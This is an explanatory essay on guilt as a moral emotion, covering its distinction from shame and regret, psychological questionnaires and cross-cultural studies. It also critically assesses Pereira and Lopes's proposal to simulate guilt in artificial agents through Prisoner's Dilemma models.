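# Guilt as a moral emotion, its presence across cultures, and the case for simulating it in artificial agents

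## What is guilt, and why simulate it?

Guilt is the unpleasant feeling of having done wrong. It often moves people to confess, apologise or repair the harm. Psychologists group it with shame and embarrassment as a "self-conscious" emotion, one that arises when people evaluate themselves. Most research on guilt concerns human beings, but computer scientists have also tried to build it into artificial agents. In *Is It Possible to Program Artificial Emotions?* (2020), Luís Moniz Pereira and António Lopes proposed guilt as a starting point for machines with morals. Their argument draws on psychology, anthropology and game theory, so it depends heavily on what the word "guilt" covers.

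### One broken promise

Suppose Maya promises to drive a friend to a hospital appointment but takes a better offer that morning, and the friend misses the appointment. Maya is at fault, even if she never thinks about it again. The philosophy blog post *Is Guilt a Moral Emotion?* distinguishes being at fault from feeling guilty. Maya might do wrong and feel nothing, or she might feel guilty for forgetting a promise that she only thinks she made.

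*When style meets strategy* sums up the usual contrast between guilt and shame: the guilty person thinks "I did something bad", while the ashamed person thinks "I am a bad person". Maya feels ashamed if she sees the missed appointment as proof that she is a selfish friend, and probably more so if other friends have heard about it. Researchers increasingly treat the two feelings as overlapping, and *The Moralizing Effect* reports that laypeople do not use the two words consistently.

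Regret is broader than guilt. Maya would regret the broken promise, but she would also regret missing an appointment of her own. Zeelenberg and Breugelmans, in *The Role of Interpersonal Harm in Distinguishing Regret From Guilt*, tested this difference on fifty people on a university campus. Half imagined leaving their shoes on the bathroom floor, tripping over them in the dark and breaking a foot. The other half imagined that their mother tripped and broke hers. On a scale from 0 to 10, average guilt rose from 5.3 for one's own foot to 7.8 for the mother's. Average regret rose from 6.3 to 7.2, which was not a statistically significant difference. In a second study, about a stolen bicycle, the wish to apologise more than doubled when the bicycle belonged to the mother. So guilt goes mainly with harm to others, though people also reported substantial guilt when they imagined hurting only themselves.

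Remorse has the least settled meaning of these words. The blog post describes it as taking the victim's perspective, so Maya would feel remorse when she pictures her friend waiting at the window for a car that never comes. Other writers do not make this distinction. Zeelenberg and Breugelmans mention a study of everyday speech that put regret, guilt and remorse in a single category.

Guilt itself has parts. On what the blog post calls the standard account, there are three of them:

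- a judgement (Maya thinks she acted wrongly);
- an unpleasant feeling (she feels bad about it);
- an urge to repair (she wants to apologise, or to offer a lift to the next appointment).

The judgement can be mistaken, as when a man feels guilty for buying too many socks. Maya might also feel the urge but be too frightened to ring her friend.

The post's author agrees that guilt feels unpleasant but doubts that it always brings an urge to repair. In one of the post's invented cases, somebody promises to check on a friend's flat during a holiday, soon stops bothering, and then learns that a leak has done serious damage. This person feels bad but gets angry with the friend, insisting that the pipes were faulty, that it was bad luck, and that the friend is overreacting. The author concludes that guilt moves people to get rid of the feeling, and that making amends is only one way to do so. Many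 psychologists would describe the case differently. *The psychophysiology of guilt in healthy adults* lists denial and lashing out among the effects of shame and reserves repair for guilt, so by its account the flat-sitter is ashamed. An invented case cannot settle the matter, but it shows that the link between guilt and amends is open to dispute, which matters to anyone who wants guilt in a machine for the sake of the amends.

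So far Maya has felt guilty only after the fact. If she had imagined how she would feel that evening when she was considering the better offer, she might have kept her promise. Expecting to feel guilty is called anticipatory guilt, and it can deter people from doing wrong. In *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues (2017) stress that people who expect to feel guilty keep to norms even where nobody would retaliate. Anticipatory guilt may appeal more to engineers than guilt felt afterward, because it prevents harm instead of prompting an apology for it.

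### What makes an emotion moral

The most widely cited definition of moral emotions comes from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. In *The Moral Emotions*, Haidt (2003) defines them as emotions that concern the good of society as a whole, or at least of someone other than the person judging or acting. More recent work, such as *Guilt emotion and decision-making under uncertainty*, still uses this definition. Haidt adds that an emotion is more typical of the class if it arises easily in people with no stake in what happened, as anger does at an injustice in a newspaper story. It is also more typical if it pushes people to help others or uphold the social order.

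Guilt does very well on Haidt's test of whether an emotion motivates people to help others. He holds that, of shame, embarrassment and guilt, only guilt does so directly. Guilt does badly on the test of whether people feel an emotion when they have no stake, because it is nearly always about something one has done oneself. Haidt therefore uses another test, a comparison with Homo economicus, the imaginary creature of economic theory who cares only about her own welfare. She would keep a promise to avoid punishment, but she would feel nothing over a harm that only she knew about. People often feel guilty about such harms, so guilt counts as moral on this test. Haidt calls the resulting ranking of emotions "highly speculative", but the comparison applies easily to machines. An agent that pursues only its own payoff is Homo economicus, and guilt would give it a reason to avoid harms that don't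 otherwise reduce that payoff.

Some guilt has no obvious connection with morality. The blog post describes someone who feels guilty after spending their holiday savings on sweets, though they agree that morality never required the holiday. Haidt acknowledges that people report such guilt, over a broken diet for instance, but suggests that when the feeling goes beyond simple regret, it is really shame. He may be right. The ratings for the broken foot do not settle the question, because people who rate their feelings on a scale marked "guilt" may mean something else by the word.

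Survivor guilt is harder to explain away. In *Survivor Guilt*, MacKenzie and Zhao describe Jeff, a cancer patient who survived when Allen, a fellow patient he had befriended during treatment, died. Jeff could not understand why a good person had died while he got to live, though he never accused himself of failing to save Allen. Clinicians and researchers have described such feelings in survivors of the Holocaust and of Hiroshima, and in people who kept their jobs when colleagues lost theirs. Blameless accidents raise a similar problem. In *Guilt without Perceived Wrongdoing*, Zhao recounts how Darin Strauss, at eighteen, hit and killed a classmate whose bicycle had swerved across two lanes in front of his car. The police found him not at fault and he did not blame himself, but he felt guilty for decades.

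These cases conflict with the view that people feel guilt only when they see themselves as blameworthy. A defender of that view can reply that survivors mistakenly blame themselves, or that they feel some other emotion and call it guilt. MacKenzie and Zhao find it implausible that someone in Jeff's position could think he was to blame. Against the second reply, they point out that ordinary speakers call the feeling guilt while knowing that they did nothing wrong. This is not very strong evidence, because people use "guilt" and "shame" loosely. Their better argument is that survivor guilt hurts and prompts apologies and attempts at repair, just as guilt over a wrong does. Without a prior commitment to the theory, there seems little reason to count these as two emotions.

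They propose that guilt is the feeling of being unable to justify oneself to others. A person can be in that position without being at fault, merely by benefiting from an inequality that is bad because it came about by luck or because it violates solidarity within a group. Guilt then serves to restore a balance between people rather than to punish oneself. In a doctoral thesis at the University of Tartu, the philosopher Heidy Meriste describes this kind of guilt differently, as moral sadness at having contributed to a bad situation, according to Research in Estonia's *Survivor's guilt does not get enough attention* (2026). *Survivor's Guilt* reports that the default view among moral philosophers in the English-speaking world is that such guilt is normally not reasonable. But people can feel guilt even when it is unreasonable, so this view does not save the claim that guilt always contains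 a judgement of wrongdoing.

"The feeling of having done wrong" therefore defines the central cases of guilt but leaves out some real ones. This matters little for simulation, because the computer scientists model only the guilt that follows an agent's own wrong act, not guilt over merely faring better than a neighbour.

### The proposal of Pereira and Lopes

Pereira and Lopes arrive at guilt from a problem about trust. They expect people to share decisions with machines from many different manufacturers, and they doubt that fixed prohibitions would be of much use in such company. (Their example is Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to harm a human being and require it to obey orders and preserve itself.) What the group needs, they think, is a shared moral vocabulary, so that any of its members can admit a fault and act accordingly. Nobody knows how to program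 the whole of human morality, with its reasoning and justification, so they look for one small piece to begin with. It should be a piece that does not depend on the values of one culture. The argument for guilt then runs roughly as follows:

1. People in all cultures recognise guilt.
2. Guilt supports cooperation, because it makes wrongdoing painful for the wrongdoer and prompts amends.
3. Programmers can simulate guilt, by making an agent punish itself after a wrong and change its behaviour.
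4. Work on machine morality can therefore start with guilt.

Pereira and Lopes write that guilt is present in all cultures and that people everywhere can recognise it, but their chapter cites no cross-cultural study for either claim. Its reference list has three entries: a story by Asimov, a book on deceit and self-deception by the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers, and the 2017 simulation paper that Pereira wrote with Lenaerts and others. The only religious tradition it discusses is Catholicism, with its original sin, confession and absolution. Neither claim is obvious, and Haidt had already noted suggestions that guilt does not exist in some non-Western cultures, or is barely developed there as a concept.

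The claims about cooperation and simulation are better supported, by several years of modelling. *Guilt for Non-Humans*, a short undated paper by Pereira, Han and colleagues whose latest reference is from 2016, sets out the idea. On culture, it says only that guilt is "widespread, for some reason". It considers only guilt over actual harm to others and leaves out shame, because a model of shame would also have to represent reputation. Pereira, Han and colleagues argue that guilt should help a population by inhibiting harm before an act and by leading to apology afterwards, which invites forgiveness. They add that guilt does not need a human body to be useful, which makes it possible to apply the idea to programs as well as people.

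*Guilt for Non-Humans* proposes an experiment but reports no results. The team already had a model in which agents break agreements, apologise, forgive and take revenge. They proposed to split each defecting type of agent into a version with guilt and a version without, perhaps in equal numbers at the start, and to let agents copy one another. Agents with guilt would apologise more often and give up more of their payoff with each apology. The team predicted that guilt would make cooperation emerge sooner and that agents with guilt would eventually recover the extra payoff they gave up, partly because others forgive a guilty apology more readily.

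Two papers from 2017 turned the plan into working models: the one on social manifestation and a companion, Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues' *Evolutionary Game Theory Modelling of Guilt*. The 2020 chapter repeats the old prediction in nearly the same words and then says that the models prove "that machines must feel guilt". The findings were more conditional, because guilt persisted only among agents that felt none towards a partner that defected without showing guilt.

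The models also simplify guilt by leaving out compensation for the victim. In the 2017 simulations, a guilty agent gives up part of its own payoff, called the guilt cost (γ), but the wronged partner gains nothing from this. Some agents also change their behaviour. Pereira and his co-authors describe the lost payoff as a sincere apology or, where an apology is impossible, as self-punishment. Haidt, however, reports little empirical support for the old psychoanalytic idea that guilt creates a desire for punishment. He says that guilty people apologise and confess to restore a relationship.

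### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The team tests its agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player gains by defecting, though both do better if both cooperate. Imagine two neighbours who have promised to help each other move house. To cooperate is to turn up and carry boxes, and to defect is to accept the help and stay at home when one's own turn comes. Each chooses without knowing what the other will do. With the payoffs that Pereira and his co-authors use, a player receives:

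| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 1 | −1 |
| **Player defects** | 2 | 0 |

Defecting earns a player 2 points instead of 1 if the other player cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the other defects. Defecting is worth one point more either way, so a player who cares only about points will defect. Two such players end up with 0 each, when they could have had 1 each by cooperating.

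Players in the simulations repeat the game with the same partner, for ten rounds in the main runs. Over ten rounds, two players who always cooperate earn 10 points each, two who always defect earn nothing, and two who take turns exploiting each other earn only 5 each (five rounds at 2 and five at −1). Repetition alone does not remove the temptation to defect, because a player who always defects against a partner who always cooperates earns 20 points and leaves the partner with −10.

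An agent that defects on a cooperator and then feels guilty receives 2 − γ points, where γ is the amount subtracted for guilt. Defecting earns only one point more than cooperating, so if γ is above 1, the guilty defector earns less in that round than it would have by cooperating. An agent that could foresee this loss would do better to cooperate, which is anticipatory guilt in its simplest arithmetical form. If the agent defects anyway and γ is 1.1, one of the values in the 2017 paper, it keeps 0.9 points from the round, while a defector without guilt keeps 2. In a population whose members tend to copy whoever earns more, that difference makes guilt less likely to spread.

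## How is guilt told apart from shame and measured?

A programmer knows how guilty a simulated agent is because the programmer chose the value of γ, but psychologists mostly have to ask people how guilty they feel, and people often use "guilt" and "shame" for the same feeling. To measure guilt, psychologists therefore need a theory of how it differs from shame, and they disagree about that theory.

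### Act, audience or relationship

The distinction between guilt ("I did something bad") and shame ("I am a bad person") goes back to *Shame and Guilt in Neurosis* (1971), by the American psychologist and psychoanalyst Helen Block Lewis. The psychologist June Tangney built a research programme on this idea and worked out what it implies for behaviour. If Maya breaks a promise to a friend, she can do something about it, so guilt should lead her to apologise. If she decides that she is selfish by nature, she has nothing obvious to mend, and shame should make her avoid her friend.

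On another theory, shame needs an audience and guilt does not. *Negative Self-Conscious Emotions*, a university textbook chapter, offers some support. It says that people describing shame reported more concern with what others were thinking than people describing guilt, but people can have that concern when they are alone. A 2006 brain-imaging experiment by Finger and colleagues, summarised in Singh and Bhushan's (2025) systematic review *Understanding shame, guilt, embarrassment and pride*, tested the effect of an audience directly. Sixteen people imagined committing moral wrongs and social blunders, with or without onlookers. For moral wrongs, onlookers raised shame and embarrassment slightly and left guilt unchanged. For social blunders, they raised all three, guilt least. An audience therefore seems to matter more to shame than to guilt, but if shame depended on being seen, onlookers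 should have raised it more than slightly for moral wrongs. The experiment had too few participants to settle the question.

Baumeister, Stillwell and Heatherton (1994) trace guilt to close relationships. They define it as an unpleasant state that goes with possible objections to a person's actions, inaction, circumstances or intentions. This definition implies someone who might object, and by including circumstances it covers survivors such as Jeff, who had done nothing wrong. The theory also fits the finding that people felt guiltier over their mother's broken foot than over their own.

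The relationship theory fits less well with guilt over breaking a rule when nobody gets hurt. Myyry, Helkama and colleagues (2021), in *Explorations in Reported Moral Behaviors, Values, and Moral Emotions in Four Countries*, used a modified version of Tangney's questionnaire that separates "empathic" guilt, over harm to others, from "norm-breaking" guilt. Among 758 students in Bulgaria, Estonia, Finland and Portugal, norm-breaking guilt was more closely associated with students' reported good and bad behaviour than empathic guilt was. Myyry and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people who valued conformity scored higher on norm-breaking guilt but not on empathic guilt. A defender of the relationship theory could answer that people learn rules from those they are close to, but some guilt still seems to be about the rule itself.

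The choice between these theories may matter less for measurement than one would expect. In *Shame Proneness and Guilt Proneness* (Wolf, Cohen and colleagues, 2010), the same participants completed five questionnaires based on different theories of the two emotions. A factor analysis, which groups answers that rise and fall together, put all the guilt scales in one group and all the shame scales in another.

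That result did not hold in a 2003 study by Harris, which Singh and Bhushan include. Among 720 people whom police had stopped for drink-driving, guilt and shame formed a single factor, which was associated with more empathy and less hostility. Perhaps people find it easier to separate the act from the self when they imagine a wrong than after an arrest. Singh and Bhushan complain that most researchers treat these emotions as separate categories and ignore how often they occur together.

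### "If only I hadn't"

Niedenthal, Tangney and Gavanski (1994), in *"If only I weren't" versus "if only I hadn't"*, tested Lewis's theory by studying counterfactual thinking, or imagining how the past could have gone differently. In one series of studies, participants read about situations likely to evoke guilt or shame, or described their own experiences of these emotions, then listed changes that would have undone the bad outcome. They tended to change their actions when the situation involved guilt (Maya might say "if only I hadn't taken the better offer") and their personal qualities when it involved shame ("if only I weren't so selfish").

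This result could merely reflect how people have learned to use the two words. The other series is more informative because everyone imagined a situation that could evoke either emotion. The researchers led some participants to imagine undoing it by changing their behaviour, and these participants expected to feel more guilt than those led to change something about themselves, who expected more shame. So what people imagine changing can affect which emotion they expect to feel.

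The participants in the second series only predicted their feelings about an imagined event. In addition, Zeelenberg, van Dijk and colleagues (1998) point out in *Emotional Reactions to the Outcomes of Decisions* that the 1994 study proposed that counterfactuals work by changing what people see as the cause, but did not measure those perceptions.

Zeelenberg and his co-authors used the same method on regret and disappointment. They asked 65 students to recall a regret and another 65 a disappointment, and then to write down four ways the event might not have happened. Students with a regret mostly changed their own actions, while students with a disappointment mostly changed the situation. So although "if only I hadn't" separates guilt from shame fairly well, it does not separate guilt from regret. *Shame and the motivation to change the self* compared shame, guilt and regret over real events,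 and found that regret was the emotion that predicted an interest in mentally undoing the past and repairing the harm.

### The questionnaires

Groenvynck, Dillen and Fontaine (2011) call Tangney's Test of Self-Conscious Affect (TOSCA) the gold standard in this field. Respondents read fifteen short scenarios and rate how likely they would be to react in each of several ways, usually from 1 (not likely) to 5 (very likely). If Maya's broken promise were a scenario, the reactions might look like this:

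- "I ought to make it up to her" (guilt);
- "I'm a selfish friend" (shame);
- "The hospital should have sent a car" (blaming something else);
- "She'll find another lift" (detachment).

A person's guilt-proneness score is the sum of their ratings of the guilt reactions across all the scenarios. Respondents rate every reaction, so they can score high on both guilt and shame, and many do. *What do the TOSCA guilt and shame scales really measure* (Giner-Sorolla, Piazza and Espinosa, 2011) reports correlations of .56 and .25 between the two scores in two student samples. Tangney therefore recommends removing the overlap statistically. In this literature, "shame-free guilt" is what remains of a guilt score after researchers remove the part that the shame score predicts.

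The Guilt and Shame Proneness scale (GASP) is newer. Cohen, Wolf and colleagues (2011), in *Guilt and Shame Proneness Scale (GASP)*, give sixteen items, each with one situation and one reaction, which respondents rate from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely). Four items belong to each of four subscales:

| Subscale | Example of a situation | Reaction to rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Guilt: judging the act** | Keeping extra change that a shop assistant gave by mistake | Feeling uncomfortable about it |
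| **Guilt: repair** | Revealing a friend's secret, which the friend never discovers | Trying harder to keep secrets |
| **Shame: judging the self** | Tearing an article out of a library journal, after which a teacher tells the class | Feeling like a bad person |
| **Shame: withdrawal** | Hearing criticism from the boss in front of colleagues after a big mistake | Pretending to be ill and going home |

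A subscale score is the sum or the average of its four ratings. Suppose someone gives 6 for the extra change, 7 for remorse over a secret felony, 4 for hiding a wine stain under a chair, and 5 for feeling terrible about undiscovered lies. Their average score for judging the act is (6 + 7 + 4 + 5) / 4 = 5.5.

GASP's guilt items describe wrongs that stay private, while its shame items describe embarrassments that become public. The scale thus combines Lewis's theory with the audience theory, so researchers cannot use it to test which is right. Its four repair items cover only better conduct in future, not apology or compensation, perhaps because an apology would reveal the wrong.

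Each subscale has only four items, and reliability varies between subscales. Researchers usually check it with Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when people's answers to the items on a scale agree more closely, and they prefer a value of at least .70. In *Guilt, Shame and Academic Misconduct*, the two guilt subscales fell below that, at .68 and .61. A survey of Chinese university students, *Emotional Dysregulation-Mediated Associations Between Guilt Proneness, Shame Proneness, and Internet Gaming Disorder*, found higher values, from .70 to .84 across all four subscales.

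### Feeling guilty or wanting to make amends

"I ought to make it up to her" is a plan, and Maya could have it without feeling bad. Critics of TOSCA think people can likewise score high on its guilt scale without feeling bad. Giner-Sorolla and his co-authors cite two earlier analyses. In one, the items most typical of the scale were about making amends. In the other, guilt scores were only very weakly related to how guilty people generally felt, while shame scores were strongly related to both general guilt and general shame.

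If guilt is about a particular act, people should feel it only after they have done something wrong, so a test of guilt-proneness such as TOSCA need not predict how they feel on an ordinary day. To test this, Giner-Sorolla and his colleagues set up a situation in which participants did something wrong.

In their first experiment, most of the 77 participating students at the University of Kent rated an applicant for a teaching job whose CV implied that she was Black, Muslim or lesbian. An experimenter then gave each of them a made-up score indicating "subtle, almost overt prejudice". A control group rated nobody and got no score. After reporting their current feelings, the students went to another room for what they believed was a separate study. There they divided £200,000 among charities, some of which served the same minorities, and answered questions about their attitudes to these groups.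 They took TOSCA last.

The students who had apparently shown prejudice against the Black or Muslim applicant felt guiltier than the others. But within this group, TOSCA guilt scores had a correlation of only .03 with feelings of guilt. Students with higher guilt scores did express less prejudice and give more to the minority charities. Shame scores had a correlation of .44 with feelings of shame but no relation to giving. A second experiment, with 78 students and only the Black applicant, gave similar results, though the link between guilt scores and donations fell just short of statistical significance.

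The samples were small and mostly young women. The researchers also changed their plan after finding that students felt no compunction about the lesbian applicant, and counted those students with the control group. The guilt scale was unreliable (alphas of .69 and .63), which tends to hide real correlations. Yet the scale predicted what students did, so unreliability alone does not explain why it failed to predict what they felt.

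Tangney and her co-author Ronda Dearing responded to earlier criticism of this kind by arguing that ordinary people confuse the words "guilt" and "shame", so each scale shouldn't be expected to match its own word. Giner-Sorolla and his colleagues reply that the confusion should work in both directions, so TOSCA guilt scores should predict feelings that people call shame, but they predicted hardly any feelings.

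Myyry and her co-authors mention a better reply, that the motivation to help others goes so closely with the other elements of guilt that the distinction does not really seem to exist. This is reasonable if the judgement, the feeling and the urge to repair normally occur together. In the Kent experiments, however, they did not occur together just after an apparent wrong, when that should have been easiest to find. It seems safer to read a TOSCA guilt score as readiness to make amends, and a program that always picked the considerate answer would score very high.

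### When guilt does harm

Freud and later psychoanalysts saw guilt as self-punishment and, in excess, as a cause of mental disorder, according to *A Comparison of the Social-Adaptive Perspective and Functionalist Perspective*, a review of research on guilt and shame. Tangney's tradition instead treats guilt as healthy and shame as the harmful emotion. Part of this disagreement comes from how researchers measure these emotions.

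Harder and Zalma (1990), in *The Personal Feelings Questionnaire (PFQ-2)*, took a simpler approach than TOSCA. Respondents rate how often they have feelings such as "intense guilt", "remorse" and "worry about hurting or injuring someone". There are no scenarios, so the guilt need not attach to any particular act. Psychologists call it generalised guilt, as opposed to the contextual guilt that TOSCA is meant to capture. (Even with single words and phrases, the two emotions did not separate cleanly. "Self-consciousness" and "feeling humiliated", which belonged to the shame scale, grouped with the guilt items instead.)

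Gambin and Sharp used both tests in 2018 with 117 adolescents in an American psychiatric hospital. According to Singh and Bhushan's summary, generalised guilt and both kinds of shame helped account for the link between sharing other people's feelings and symptoms of depression. Contextual guilt did not, but it was related to understanding other people's feelings, which had no connection with depression. Singh and Bhushan include this study even though they say they excluded psychiatric patients, and its results may not hold for adolescents outside hospital.

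The two questionnaires also differ in that one mostly measures plans to make amends and the other measures painful feelings. A depressed teenager will probably report many painful feelings whatever their cause, so the comparison doesn't show that guilt about a specific act is harmless.

Guilt about specific acts can also clearly do harm. *Beyond Self-Blame*, an interview study with bereaved parents, describes a mother who wondered for more than two years whether taking her son to a dermatologist had contributed to his death. Another parent kept thinking, "What if I hadn't left?" These thoughts concern particular decisions and have exactly the form that Niedenthal and her colleagues found in guilt. But the parents could neither undo the decisions nor make amends for them, and may have had nothing to make amends for. Guilt seems easier to live with when there is something to repair. This fits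 what psychologists call the functionalist view, that guilt and shame can each help or harm, depending on how intense they are, how long they last and whether they suit the situation.

### Children, faces and brains

Watson, Gomez and Gullone (2016), in *The Shame and Guilt Scales of the Test of Self-Conscious Affect-Adolescent (TOSCA-A)*, gave the TOSCA-A to 699 children aged eight to eleven. Guilt and shame formed two related but distinct factors, so children this young already answer the two kinds of question differently. The result does not show when guilt begins, because the test only works with children who can understand a written scenario and imagine a reaction to it.

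Psychologists have to study guilt in younger children by observing their behaviour. Charles Darwin observed his young son William, though he did not clearly distinguish guilt from shame. The two are hard to tell apart by sight at any age. Singh and Bhushan report that people in several countries recognise shame from a lowered head and gaze, but that no research has found a reliably recognisable expression of guilt. An observer therefore has to infer the feeling from what a child does, such as hiding a broken toy or trying to mend it.

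Physical measures do not yet reliably distinguish guilt from shame. In a study of 31 young men, Bhushan and colleagues found that picture stories about guilt warmed the cheeks and forehead more than stories about shame or remorse did. The sample was small and included only men, and a warm face could have many causes. Brain scans are no clearer. Singh and Bhushan write in their results that guilt activates the upper part of the medial prefrontal cortex and pride the lower part, but their discussion reverses the two.

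## Is guilt present in every culture?

Neither faces nor brain scans reliably reveal guilt, so researchers who want to know whether people in other cultures feel it have to ask them, usually in another language. The claim that guilt is present in all cultures also runs together at least four others:

- Every language has a word for guilt.
- People everywhere can feel guilt, whatever they call it.
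- The same events make people feel guilty everywhere.
- Guilt matters equally everywhere.

Any of these could be true without the others. If Maya spoke a language with a single word for guilt and shame, she could still feel responsible for the missed appointment and want to make it up to her friend. If she lived among people who took promises lightly, she might feel no guilt about the appointment but a lot about missing a relative's funeral. And even if she felt guilty about the same things as an American, her neighbours might care much more about whether she had disgraced her family.

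Pereira and Lopes's argument depends on people everywhere being able to feel guilt. It probably does not require cultures to share a word for guilt or a list of wrongs, because a programmer can change both from place to place. If guilt mattered little in some cultures, it would be a less useful starting point there, though still a familiar one.

### Guilt cultures and shame cultures

Much of the doubt about whether guilt is universal goes back to *The Chrysanthemum and the Sword* (1946), in which the American anthropologist Ruth Benedict described the United States as a guilt culture and Japan as a shame culture. People in a guilt culture behave well because their own conscience would trouble them if they didn't, while people in a shame culture do so because of what others would think. The book grew out of wartime research for the American government. Benedict could not visit Japan, so she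 relied on interviews with Japanese immigrants and on books and films.

Her contrast is about how societies keep people in line, so it conflicts only with the claim that guilt matters equally everywhere. Other scholars turned it into a claim about what people can feel. Breugelmans (2004), in *Cross-cultural (non)equivalence in emotions*, names Margaret Mead among those who thought people in shame cultures do not feel guilt at all. Critics were disputing this by the 1950s, and the usual view now is that cultures differ in how much they emphasise each emotion.

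One early test took place in Hawaii, where previous researchers had described the Samoan community as built entirely on shame. *A Narrative Review about Prosocial and Antisocial Behavior in Childhood* (Maggi, Zaccaria and colleagues, 2022) describes how Grinder and colleagues gave 19 Samoan and 15 white American children a shooting game with a toy ray gun. All the Samoans and eight of the Americans falsified their scores to earn a reward, which the researchers took as a sign of weaker conscience among the Samoans. But when the same children completed stories about wrongdoing, the Samoans showed a moderately strong tendency toward remorse, confession and restitution. The study included only 34 children from one school, and the cheating could reflect many things, such as how badly each child wanted the reward. Still, the stories are hard to reconcile with the idea that Samoan children could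 not feel guilt.

A larger comparison also fits Benedict's contrast poorly. According to Maggi and colleagues, Furukawa and co-workers gave the children's version of TOSCA to 144 Japanese, 180 Korean and 688 American children in a 2012 study. Japanese children scored highest on shame, as Benedict would have predicted, but Korean children scored highest on guilt, followed by Japanese and then American children. The comparison is imperfect because the Japanese children were the youngest, at eight or nine, and TOSCA measures readiness to make amends better than it measures feeling. Still, if America has a guilt culture, its children should be ready to make amends, and they were the least ready of the three groups on this test.

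Many psychologists now prefer a broader contrast between individualist cultures, which value independence, and collectivist cultures, which value fitting in with others, but this has not made the predictions any clearer. Breugelmans notes that one theorist expected collectivists to feel more shame, while two others expected them to focus more on guilt. *A multidimensional approach to the relationship between individualism-collectivism and guilt and shame* reviews the literature and finds no consistent link between either emotion and either kind of culture. Its own study of 1,466 people in the United States, India, China, Iran and Spain therefore also took into account how hierarchical their cultural outlook was.

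The classicist E. R. Dodds applied Benedict's contrast to ancient Greece, which he thought had changed from a shame culture into a guilt culture. Dein (2013), in *The Origins of Jewish Guilt*, recounts one of Dodds's main examples, from the *Iliad*. After stealing Achilles's mistress, Agamemnon says that he was not the cause, because a goddess had taken away his understanding. Dodds believed that such passages record how people of the time really experienced their actions. He may be right, but people who have a word for guilt also blame outside forces, so an excuse is poor evidence that the person making it cannot feel guilt.

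Some of this work also reflects a value judgement. *Moral Psychology of Shame in Early Confucian Philosophy* cites Benedict and Dodds for a Western tradition that treats guilt as healthy and mature and shame as inferior, a ranking that many psychologists and philosophers now reject. A scholar who considers guilt the more advanced emotion may be too quick to conclude that other peoples lack it.

### Surveys of people who have the word

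Scherer and Wallbott (1994), in *Evidence for Universality and Cultural Variation of Differential Emotion Response Patterning*, used questionnaires from 37 countries on five continents to study whether people everywhere experience particular emotions in similar ways. They found both common patterns and differences between cultures. Breugelmans reports that in their 1995 analysis of shame and guilt, the two emotions were more distinct in collectivist societies than in individualist ones. This is the opposite of what one would expect if guilt were a Western emotion that people in collectivist societies treated as a kind of shame.

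Breugelmans and his co-workers first asked Indonesian and Dutch students to rate a large set of situations for how much shame and guilt each would cause. The researchers then picked situations that strongly evoked one or the other, and asked students in Belgium, Indonesia, Mexico and the Netherlands to rate them on 47 characteristics, such as feeling responsible, blushing or wanting to apologise. The table gives the range of correlations across the four countries for six of these characteristics. A correlation near 1 means that students rated the same situations highest for guilt (or shame) and for that characteristic.

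| Characteristic | Correlation with guilt | Correlation with shame |
|---|---|---|
| **Having done damage** | .94 to .99 | −.36 to .02 |
| **Wanting to repair** | .88 to .97 | −.46 to −.30 |
| **Others will disapprove** | .88 to .95 | −.11 to .11 |
| **Wanting to hide** | −.68 to −.22 | .75 to .90 |
| **Blushing** | −.85 to −.38 | .67 to .87 |
| **Feeling powerless and small** | −.46 to .55 | .65 to .77 |

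In all four countries, students associated guilt with having done damage and wanting to repair it, and shame with blushing and wanting to hide. Of the 47 characteristics, 35 fell in much the same place on a scale from guilt to shame in every country. The other twelve varied more. Feeling powerless and small went with shame everywhere, but in Mexico it also went with guilt. Several of the twelve matched the researchers' predictions best among the Belgians and the Dutch, and Breugelmans suspects that the literature the predictions were based on has a Western bias.

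The result for disapproval fits Benedict's contrast least well. The researchers had expected the thought that others will disapprove to accompany shame, but in every country it accompanied guilt, as did the thought of having failed other people's expectations. Guilt therefore does not seem to be purely private even in Belgium and the Netherlands, as one would expect if Baumeister and his colleagues are right that guilt involves possible objections from others.

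Students in all four countries also linked guilt with wanting to punish themselves, though less strongly in Indonesia (.59) than elsewhere (.85 or more). This supports the self-punishing agents of Pereira and his co-authors slightly more than Haidt's summary of the evidence did. But the students were only rating what they would want to do, and in every country they linked guilt more strongly with the wish to repair.

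The finding that guilt and shame are more distinct among collectivists did not replicate. The correlation between the two emotions was −.37 in Belgium, −.34 in Indonesia, −.28 in the Netherlands and .04 in Mexico, and none differed significantly from zero. Researchers usually class Belgium and the Netherlands as individualist and Indonesia and Mexico as collectivist, but this classification did not predict how distinct the two emotions were.

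In *Cultural differences in the meaning of guilt and shame*, Silfver-Kuhalampi, Fontaine and colleagues found that speakers of different languages distinguish guilt terms from shame terms in very similar ways, with some small differences between cultures. Guilt terms imply concern for others and a tendency to set things right, while shame terms imply feeling exposed and being ready to withdraw.

*Guilt, shame, and embarrassment* (Giorgetta, Strappini and colleagues, 2023) compared 98 Italians with 65 Americans, recruited online. The participants read sixteen short stories and rated, from 1 to 10, how strongly the main character would feel each of several emotions. In the guilt stories, the character was responsible for unjust harm to someone, criticised themselves, wanted to repair the harm and felt a tightness in the chest. Both groups gave these stories their highest ratings for guilt (*colpa*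 in Italian).

The words for shame matched less well. Italians gave *vergogna* higher ratings in the shame stories than in the guilt stories, while Americans rated "shame" about equally in both. So the English word seems closer in meaning to guilt than *vergogna* is. Giorgetta and colleagues also cite a review of anthropological work in which "shame" had no exact equivalent in Japan, Indonesia, Nepal, Tahiti or Aboriginal Australia, and a comparison of British, American and Polish speakers in which guilt varied less than shame.

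Guilt therefore seems the easier of the two emotions to translate. Giorgetta and her colleagues had written the parts of guilt into the guilt stories, including the tight chest, and participants chose the word that best suited a character with those feelings and wishes. Their agreement shows that "guilt" and *colpa* are good translations of each other, but it is weaker evidence about whether Italians and Americans would have had those feelings in the first place.

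### The same wrongs, the same amount?

Myyry and her colleagues come closer to asking what makes people feel guilty in their four-country study, which scores empathic and norm-breaking guilt separately. The broken norms include not paying for a television licence, riding the underground without a ticket and crossing the road at a red light. On a five-point scale, empathic guilt averaged 4.26 in Finland and 4.12 in each of Bulgaria, Estonia and Portugal. Norm-breaking guilt averaged 2.61 in Bulgaria, 2.68 in Finland, 3.09 in Estonia and 3.40 in Portugal.

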